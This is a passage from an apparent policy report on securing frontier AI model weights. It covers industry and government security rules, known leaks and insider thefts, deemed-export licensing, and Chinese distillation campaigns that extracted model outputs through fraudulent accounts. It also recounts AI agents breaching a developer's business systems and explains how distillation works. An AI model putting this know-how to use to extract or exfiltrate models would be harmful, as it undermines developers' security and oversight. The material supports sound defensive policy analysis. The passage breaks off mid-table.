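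Anthropic now treats state-level security as a recommendation for the whole industry. It recommends protection roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace world-leading specialists in creating new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. For the weapons case, its firm plan is to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It would delay development to strengthen security in some circumstances, such as when it had clear evidence of a significant lead over competitors.

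Anthropic's recommendations did become more demanding about insiders. For models that could automate research, it wants developers to guard against malicious staff with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. It has also begun to publish security goals with deadlines in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated on 19 October 2026. The main goal is to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Another goal, due in January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage.

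The roadmap also shows how hard the higher levels are to reach. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on general hardening. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they would slow its researchers, but had done less work on the physical security to match. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, it will have models that need SL4 under its own recommendations before the deadline for its main hardening programme.

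IFP's essay criticised two other laboratories' policies at the time. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which does not protect against crime syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI, according to the essay, made no commitment to concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The essay attributed these policies to competition, since a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not is at a disadvantage. It also noted that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm if an adversary compromises its model.

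The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers promise to protect weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others make no public promises. Actual security may be better or worse than the published policies suggest. Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but makes its progress hard for outsiders to check. Still, if a developer has deliberately excluded targeted state attacks from its security standard, critics can reasonably assume that such an attack would succeed.

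### Security duties outside export law

If the home site is this exposed, the obvious remedy is to require better security there. Among US states, California has come closest to doing so with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders.

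SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by following a modest framework. It also doesn't require an independent audit. The state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework for up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but a theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury. Developers would probably not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied a model. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical incident.

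The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and in the 2025 US rule. A company can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They have five days to report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights. Like BIS in 2025, the drafters exempted models less capable than one that anyone can download.

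The European Commission's AI Office supervises these duties and can demand documents or evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, even if the weights are on servers in California. But "adequate" is a flexible word, and the code does not explicitly require a company to withstand an attack by a top state. Regulators will have to decide how much to demand, and they have had these powers for only a few months.

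President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, encourages but does not require developers to give the government access to models before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Trump also said he did not intend to create mandatory licensing for developing or publishing models. He had withdrawn an earlier draft over concerns that it might harm US competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

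The order's stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft, as Mayer Brown (2026) notes. However, it does not require developers to guard their weights well or penalise those who guard them badly. It does direct the attorney general to prioritise cases under existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). That might deter a hacker whom American police can reach, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence officer working from their own country.

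Congress has taken a narrower approach, through military purchasing. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires, including model weights, and to apply them through contracts. The Pentagon decides whether a supplier complies, and a supplier that falls short risks losing the work. The provision applies to a laboratory only if it sells to the military, but such a laboratory might have to improve its security more widely, because protecting the military's copy achieves little if the same weights are on a less secure server for ordinary customers.

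### Whether direct duties make export conditions redundant

A critic could go further and argue that if Congress required developers to protect their weights everywhere, to a set standard and with inspections, BIS would not need to attach security conditions to exports. The law would cover the original weights as well as exported copies, and companies would not need permission each time they opened a data centre abroad.

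The critic is right about domestic coverage, and the most valuable weights often stay at the home site. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the greatest danger is the theft of models that companies are still testing or using internally. A developer has little commercial reason to send those models abroad. Other industries offer precedents for direct duties. In a separate study of security rules for nuclear, chemical and health care firms, RAND found that the bodies behind the rules created them because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

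Protecting weights stored abroad is more complicated. Congress could make an American developer responsible for its weights wherever it stores them, and the developer could pass the requirements on to a foreign host by contract. If the host then sent a copy to another company in its own country, the developer could sue for breach of contract, probably in a foreign court. Under the 2025 rule, the host would also have needed permission from BIS for that transfer, and could have lost access to American chips for ignoring the requirement. BIS can also refuse a transfer because it distrusts the host's government, even if the host's security is excellent. A law on physical and network security would not address that risk unless Congress added a rule about countries, and the result would look very much like an export control.

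Neither approach guarantees good verification. The 2025 rule's yearly outside assessments were stricter than anything in SB 53, but that difference reflects the drafters' choices, and California could add an audit requirement. Inspections are easier at home, where a regulator can enter the building and compel staff to answer questions. Abroad, BIS usually needs the host government's help to do the same, and a government that wants the weights is unlikely to cooperate.

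The best argument for licensing is that BIS decides before a copy of the weights moves, and can refuse. California's attorney general can sue only after a company has broken its own framework, and a fine can't recover stolen weights. But direct security duties could also apply in advance. Congress could require approval before a developer stores powerful weights anywhere, just as governments license nuclear plants before they operate. Trump's order shows that the administration has little interest in imposing such a requirement domestically.

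BIS can also act faster than a legislature. It wrote the 2025 rule without a new law, while California took a year to enact SB 53 after the governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024. But an agency can drop a rule just as quickly, as BIS did with this one, and a statute is harder to undo.

If RAND's estimate of about five years is right, neither law could produce an SL5 site soon. In the meantime, BIS could refuse licences to keep further copies of the weights out of weaker sites. The domestic equivalent would be to bar developers from training or using a dangerous model until they can protect it. Anthropic had voluntarily promised to hold off in this way, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Neither US law nor the EU code requires developers to wait until their sites can withstand an attack by a top state.

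The two kinds of rule are therefore redundant only if Congress passes a much stronger law than any it has passed so far. The Cipher Brief called for both government help for developers at home, because companies cannot hold off state hackers alone, and requirements like those in the 2025 rule for models stored or trained abroad.

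## Weights and AI secrets known to have leaked

RAND's scores estimate what attackers could do. Few actual losses by AI companies are publicly known, and they support the theft objection less than one might expect. Two developers lost control of model weights in 2023 and 2024, both times because someone with a lawful copy passed it on, not because a hacker broke into the developer's network. Intruders and dishonest employees have taken other things, such as internal messages and chip designs.

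### Two leaks from lawful copies

Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. Within a week, somebody with access had posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The file soon spread by torrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. One user asked to have the link added to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

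The 2025 US rule would not have covered LLaMA. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 1/180 of the threshold. Under a rule with a much lower threshold, Meta would have needed a licence to send the weights to researchers abroad, but not to an American professor in California. The leaker's identity and country are unknown, so it is unclear whether such a rule would have prevented the leak.

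Even a rule that prevented the leak would have gained only about four and a half months, because in July 2023 Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Restricting how researchers used LLaMA might have achieved more than refusing them access. Meta could have let them run the model on its own servers, which would have been enough for many experiments and left them with no file to post. But researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights.

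The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared online and users speculated that it came from Mistral. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. Mensch called it old, but The Decoder reported that in most early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model.

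The leaked file was quantised, meaning someone had rounded the model's numbers to take up less space. A 70-billion-parameter model like this one fills about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number, but only 35 gigabytes at half a byte. Quantising weakens limits on how fast data can leave a site, such as BIS's six-month test. If a cap makes the full file take six months to copy, a thief who first shrinks it to a quarter of its size can get it out in about six and a half weeks.

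Mistral had also watermarked the file. A developer that gives each customer a slightly different copy can tell whose copy leaked, which gives customers a reason to be careful, but it can't undo the leak. A US licence requirement would have helped little. Mistral is French, and it started from Llama 2, which was already public and fell below the 2025 threshold by a factor of more than 100. If the customer was French too, the weights may not have crossed a border until they were on the internet.

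These leaks count against the premise that weights mostly escape through break-ins. They support the custody argument's central claim that every additional holder creates another way for weights to leak. But they are weak evidence of how often a professional host site would leak, because Meta wanted many researchers to use LLaMA, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly". A developer that places its best model with a large cloud company takes far more care over contracts and security, and the cloud company has more to lose than a research group does.

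### Break-ins that did not reach the weights

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprints a New York Times article based on accounts from two people familiar with the incident.

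A control on weights would not have applied, because the hacker took descriptions of OpenAI's technology and not the weights themselves.

OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach in April 2023 and also informed the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). The public learned of it about 15 months later, when sources told the New York Times.

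A more recent intrusion became public because the intruders announced it. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

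Critics of weight controls can fairly cite this as evidence that outsiders can get into a leading developer's network. It is weaker evidence that they can steal weights, because a company can keep its salary records in ordinary office software and its models on separate machines with much tighter access. Someone can also use a model without having its weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that people used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model without authorisation through a vendor, not that they copied its weights.

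### How an engineer copied Google's chip secrets

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved an employee, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. He uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024).

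Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details, such as the author's name and the original folder, that the company's monitoring software used to recognise sensitive documents. The Wire China reports that Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages by December 2023. The government later alleged that 2,425 of them contained trade secrets.

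The files described Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and its systems built on graphics processors. They also covered its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. A rival could use such designs to build a better data centre, but would still have to train a model. None of the charges concerned model weights.

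In June 2022 a Beijing startup, Rongshu, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. That November he pitched it to investors in Beijing, proposing on a slide to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google had several chances to stop Ding. On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files, and this time the company noticed. He told an investigator that he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator then closed the case. Google also had a system that compared the location of an employee's laptop with the door their badge had opened. While Ding was in China, an intern swiped his badge in California at his request, but the company missed the discrepancy. Google's logs recorded about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity every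 day, which suggests how hard it is to pick out one dishonest engineer.

Then an outsider told Google about the Beijing presentation. On 29 December the company locked Ding's laptop, reviewed his network history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024. By February 2025 they had expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions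 stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

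It is unclear whether China gained anything. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. An expert witness for the defence found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the files. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

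If so, the case supports the theft objection in one respect. A disorganised thief copied secrets from one of the world's most experienced technology companies, and the company didn't discover his uploads until 19 months after the first one. A trained agent might have done better. But Ding stole documents, which are small and which many engineers need to read. Weights are much larger and few people need to copy them, so a developer has a better chance of noticing an attempt.

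### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden the device in toilet paper about two days earlier, and the data on it was encrypted. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement.

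Prosecutors say security cameras recorded the engineer on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter. They also say OpenAI's security staff found a similar device, along with his wallet and ID, in a bag he had left elsewhere. Officials believe he wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him. It saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported in November 2026.

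It is not clear from the public allegations whom the recordings were for. If prosecutors are right about the facts, the case shows a limit of any rule on employees' access, because a licence governs what an employer lets its staff see, and OpenAI had not let this engineer into the room.

### What the incidents can and cannot settle

The table compares the six main incidents. Unless otherwise noted, the fifth column refers to the 2025 rule as if BIS had been enforcing it at the time.

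| Incident | What got out | Who held it | Route | Would a weight control have applied? | Would it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Model weights | Researchers whom Meta had approved | Leak from a lawful copy | No, but a rule with a far lower threshold would have covered recipients abroad | Only under such a rule, and only if the leaker was abroad |
| Mistral's Miqu, 2024 | Weights of an older model | An early-access customer | Leak from a lawful copy | No | No |
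| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Discussions of its technology | OpenAI | Intrusion | No | No |
| Google's chip secrets, 2022–23 | Chip and software designs | Google | Insider theft | No | No |
| OpenAI recording device, 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI | Alleged insider spying | No | No |
| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Customer contact and account details | Anthropic | Intrusion by security researchers | No | No |

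The 2025 rule would have prevented none of these six incidents, but that is weak evidence against it, because BIS aimed the rule at models far more powerful than LLaMA or Miqu, and nobody in these cases is known to have taken the weights of such a model. Defenders of weight controls can say that lawful copies have leaked and that the rule would have limited such copies once models became dangerous. Critics can reply that the licence requirement would have covered neither leak and that the developers could have prevented both by keeping the weights on their own servers.

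Neither side can tell from the list which route is most common, because leaks by some routes are more likely to become public than others. Someone who posts weights on 4chan wants everyone to have them, whereas a foreign intelligence service wants its theft to stay secret, partly so that it can return for the next model. A victim that notices a theft may keep it quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year with a lesser breach, and SB 53 would not usually require the victim to report it.

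If states had stolen frontier weights five times, and each theft had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, there would be a 59 percent chance that the public had heard of none of them. A public record with no state thefts is what one would expect if none had happened, but it would also be unsurprising if several had.

Thieves who get caught are also unlikely to be typical. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had behaved more blatantly than others he has seen, advertising Google's software on a marketing tour. Google learned the extent of the theft only because of that publicity. An engineer who quietly gave the same files to an intelligence officer would not have publicised them.

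### Licensing access by nationality

The risk of theft by insiders is the strongest reason to apply export controls inside the United States, which would be done through deemed-export licences. A licence requirement would make a developer track who can access its weights. It would also let officials check an applicant against intelligence that employers don't see, including links to a foreign military or a false employment history. Officials could approve a licence on conditions, such as requiring the employee to work on the model only through monitored software. A company that ignored the conditions would risk a penalty even if nobody stole anything, whereas prosecutors can't bring a theft case until a theft has happened.

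However, the requirement would not have applied to Ding. Permanent residents are exempt, and according to The Wire China he was in the final stages of getting a green card in 2020, two years before his first upload. The 2025 rule would also have exempted him as a permanent employee of an American company. Deemed-export rules did not cover Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, either, because he was a citizen of both the United States and China. According to the US Department of Justice, he transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, including technology for detecting missile launches, and was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

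The law also classifies foreigners by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer who grew up in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. That engineer may still have relatives in Shanghai and face the same pressure from Chinese officials as a colleague who kept a Chinese passport and so counts as Chinese. BIS also said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. A company might therefore not need a licence for an engineer who has not yet looked at the weights but could copy them, even though that engineer could steal them.

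Nationality has some value as a signal. Chinese programmes for recruiting overseas talent appeal particularly to people who might want to return to China, and Ding applied to one in Shanghai. A government can also threaten relatives who live under its control. But a rule based on nationality treats a very large group as suspect to catch a very small number of people, and a foreign intelligence service can learn from the rule whom to recruit instead. Nover, in *Chinese national charged with stealing Google’s trade secrets*, reports a similar concern that export controls in general push China towards other ways of getting the technology.

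Laboratories could lose many technical staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at up to 70 percent. On that figure, even if half of the foreign-born hold green cards or US passports, about a third of all technical staff might still need a licence. Some would wait weeks or months for permission to do their jobs, and others would never get it. Rivals abroad could hire them, including laboratories in China.

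Knowledge can move to China without any theft. In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked Ding whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. He was roughly right about an engineer's general skills, and export licensing can't remove what someone already knows about linking ten thousand chips together.

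The United States has made this mistake before. Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer educated in America, left for China during the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s and helped develop its first satellite and intercontinental missile. When one of Ding's employees brought up Qian's hardships in a message, Ding asked to drop the subject. More recently, the Justice Department prosecuted a series of academics of Chinese origin under its China Initiative, which the Biden administration ended in 2022, and most of the cases failed.

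### Trade secret law and access limits

US law already punishes insiders who steal trade secrets, whatever their nationality, with up to ten years in prison per count. Prosecutors do not have to show that the thief worked for a foreign state, so the theft counts against Ding survived when the espionage counts failed. The Commerce Department investigated him alongside the FBI, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, but prosecutors did not charge him with an export offence.

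Trade secret law also gives companies a reason to guard their information, because it protects only what the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. The indictment against Ding therefore describes Google's guards, badge readers and network logs at length. But the standard is undemanding, since Google's efforts were enough for a conviction even though the company missed the theft for 19 months.

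Punishment also comes too late to retrieve a file that has reached Beijing. A sentence of just under a year may not deter an engineer who is offered a fortune by a foreign company, and is even less likely to deter one who plans never to return. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding. They were Zhisuan, the startup investor MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Such sanctions can reach people who profit abroad, but only after someone has discovered the theft and traced it to them.

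Limits on access work earlier and don't depend on nationality. Google restricted the files Ding copied to employees whose work related to them, but that didn't stop Ding, who was one of those employees. Access to weights could be limited much more tightly, because most researchers could use them through the copy-resistant software on RAND's list for SL3. Only a few engineers need to be able to move the weights.

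As an invented example, suppose that 200 people at a laboratory can copy the weights, and that each has a 0.5 percent chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is then about 63 percent. If 60 of the 200 are foreign nationals and the government refuses licences for all of them, the chance falls to about 50 percent. If the laboratory instead cuts the group to 20 people with the same mix of nationalities, it falls to about 10 percent.

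The result holds even if nationality is a fairly good guide to who will steal. Suppose each of the 60 foreign nationals is five times as likely to steal as a colleague. The chance of a theft among all 200 people would then be 89 percent. Excluding the 60 would lower it to 50 percent, while cutting the whole group to 20 would lower it to 20 percent. The real gain from cutting the group would be smaller, because a foreign service would concentrate on the 20 who remained. But a company can watch 20 people much more closely than 200, and can require two of them to approve every copy.

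A government could push developers to adopt such limits by granting deemed-export licences for foreign staff only to laboratories that have them. A domestic security law could impose the same limits on everyone with access, including US citizens.

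## Copying abilities through outputs: the distillation campaigns

A developer can limit how many employees can copy its weights, but it still has to let customers use the model. Three US security agencies say that Chinese companies have used this kind of access since at least late 2024 to train their own models on the answers they get. Public sources describe this method in far more detail than any theft of frontier weights.

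### How a rival learns from answers

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it many questions, discards the poor answers and trains its own model (the student) on the rest.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the teacher model replies that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68 and the total is 408. During training, the student model predicts this reply one piece at a time. If the student gives "340" only a 20 percent chance of coming next, the training software adjusts the student's weights slightly to raise that chance. After thousands of such problems, the student can often split up multiplications that were not in the training data. Answers that show the teacher's reasoning are therefore more useful for training than bare results.

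AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how, in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example was 2,000 tokens long, one pass through the data took about 9 × 10^18 operations, or six and a half hours on one leading chip of 2024. The threshold in the 2025 US rule was about ten million times higher. The extra training needed so little compute because Alibaba had already trained the base model.

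A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities that the developer's safeguards keep from customers. A company that distils the model must already have a good model of its own, pay for answers and train on them, and it gets only part of the original's ability. It also depends on the developer continuing to answer its queries. But it doesn't have to break into a network or recruit an employee, and it can repeat the process whenever the developer releases a better model. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

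### The September 2026 advisory

The US government set out its accusations most fully in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the FBI issued on 8 September together with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The three agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, across millions of exchanges, from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

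According to the agencies, DeepSeek began by late 2024 and drew on all four model families. Moonshot began by mid-2025 and used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. In late 2025, Alibaba began using Claude and GPT-5, and MiniMax began using Claude and Gemini. StepFun used Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026. Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

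Some details in the agencies' account do not fit together. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published the original V3 and R1 by January 2025, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. These discrepancies do not undermine the general finding, but they are a reason for caution about which models were used to train which.

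The agencies judged that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and that the advisory contains no direct evidence that the state directed the companies. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation in general, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not instruct companies to distil American models.

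The agencies also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. We can't judge that claim from the volume of data alone. If 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, little more than 1 percent of the text on which Meta trained LLaMA in 2023. Most of the models' knowledge of language and the world must have come from other text. But a small set of worked solutions can make a large difference late in training, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools.

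### The developers' figures and the Chinese replies

Anthropic has published the most figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, it told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 such accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Hacker News.

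Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, Lawfare reports. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek had used distillation to free-ride on American laboratories, according to Asia Times. The totals are hard to compare, because an exchange can be a single line or a long coding session, and each developer decides which traffic to count. Developers also have a commercial interest in blaming a cheaper rival's success on copying. Still, they can look for copying in their own logs, whereas they may not notice a spy stealing their weights.

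DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered the February accusation when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In July, after the White House said Moonshot had distilled Fable, Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, did reply. He joked that the company must have set a Guinness record, since Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

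Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from Fable alone. They don't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers, which would take much less time. Anthropic also first released Fable in June, then restored access on 1 July after a government order.

China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, said that the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models too. Asia Times reports that one American company, Thinking Machines Lab, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its own model. But Moonshot publishes its weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, found researchers outside government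 who also saw no evidence for the claim about K3, and some who credited its technical innovations.

### What Washington did

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, described "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns in a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports.

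Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and American technology shares fell. On 22 July Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Bessent also announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property.

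It has produced no publicly known result. By mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers of open-weight models on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist, over distillation. It also had not issued a comprehensive policy on the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Sanctions would have come too late to contain K3 anyway, because Moonshot had planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July.

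The government also had trouble defining the offence. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials treated small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but called it theft when a company did it at industrial scale through fraudulent accounts or in breach of a developer's terms. That distinction depends largely on contracts that American companies write themselves. Those companies also face lawsuits from authors and artists who say the companies trained models on their work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

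The US government has left most of the defence against distillation to developers. The September advisory urged them to look for suspicious traffic, share what they find and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. OpenAI had already suspended API users linked to Alibaba in June, and Anthropic added new safeguards in October.

These measures seem to be partly working. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because developers had become better at blocking distillation, a person familiar with the matter said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same source expected the new US limits on renting chips abroad to delay the model further. This is one anonymous account of one model, but it suggests that the developer and the chip supplier can each slow a company that distils.

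### How far the copies trail

The April memorandum itself said that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). How far distilled models fall short depends on the test.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Three months later, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). Kimi K3 trailed only those two models on broader measures by Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk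 of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

Tests of hacking ability gave very different results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, compared K3 with the American models that were best at cyber tasks. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. In one test, models had to write working attacks that exploited 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. In another, they had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

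| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the browser flaws | 32% | 76% |
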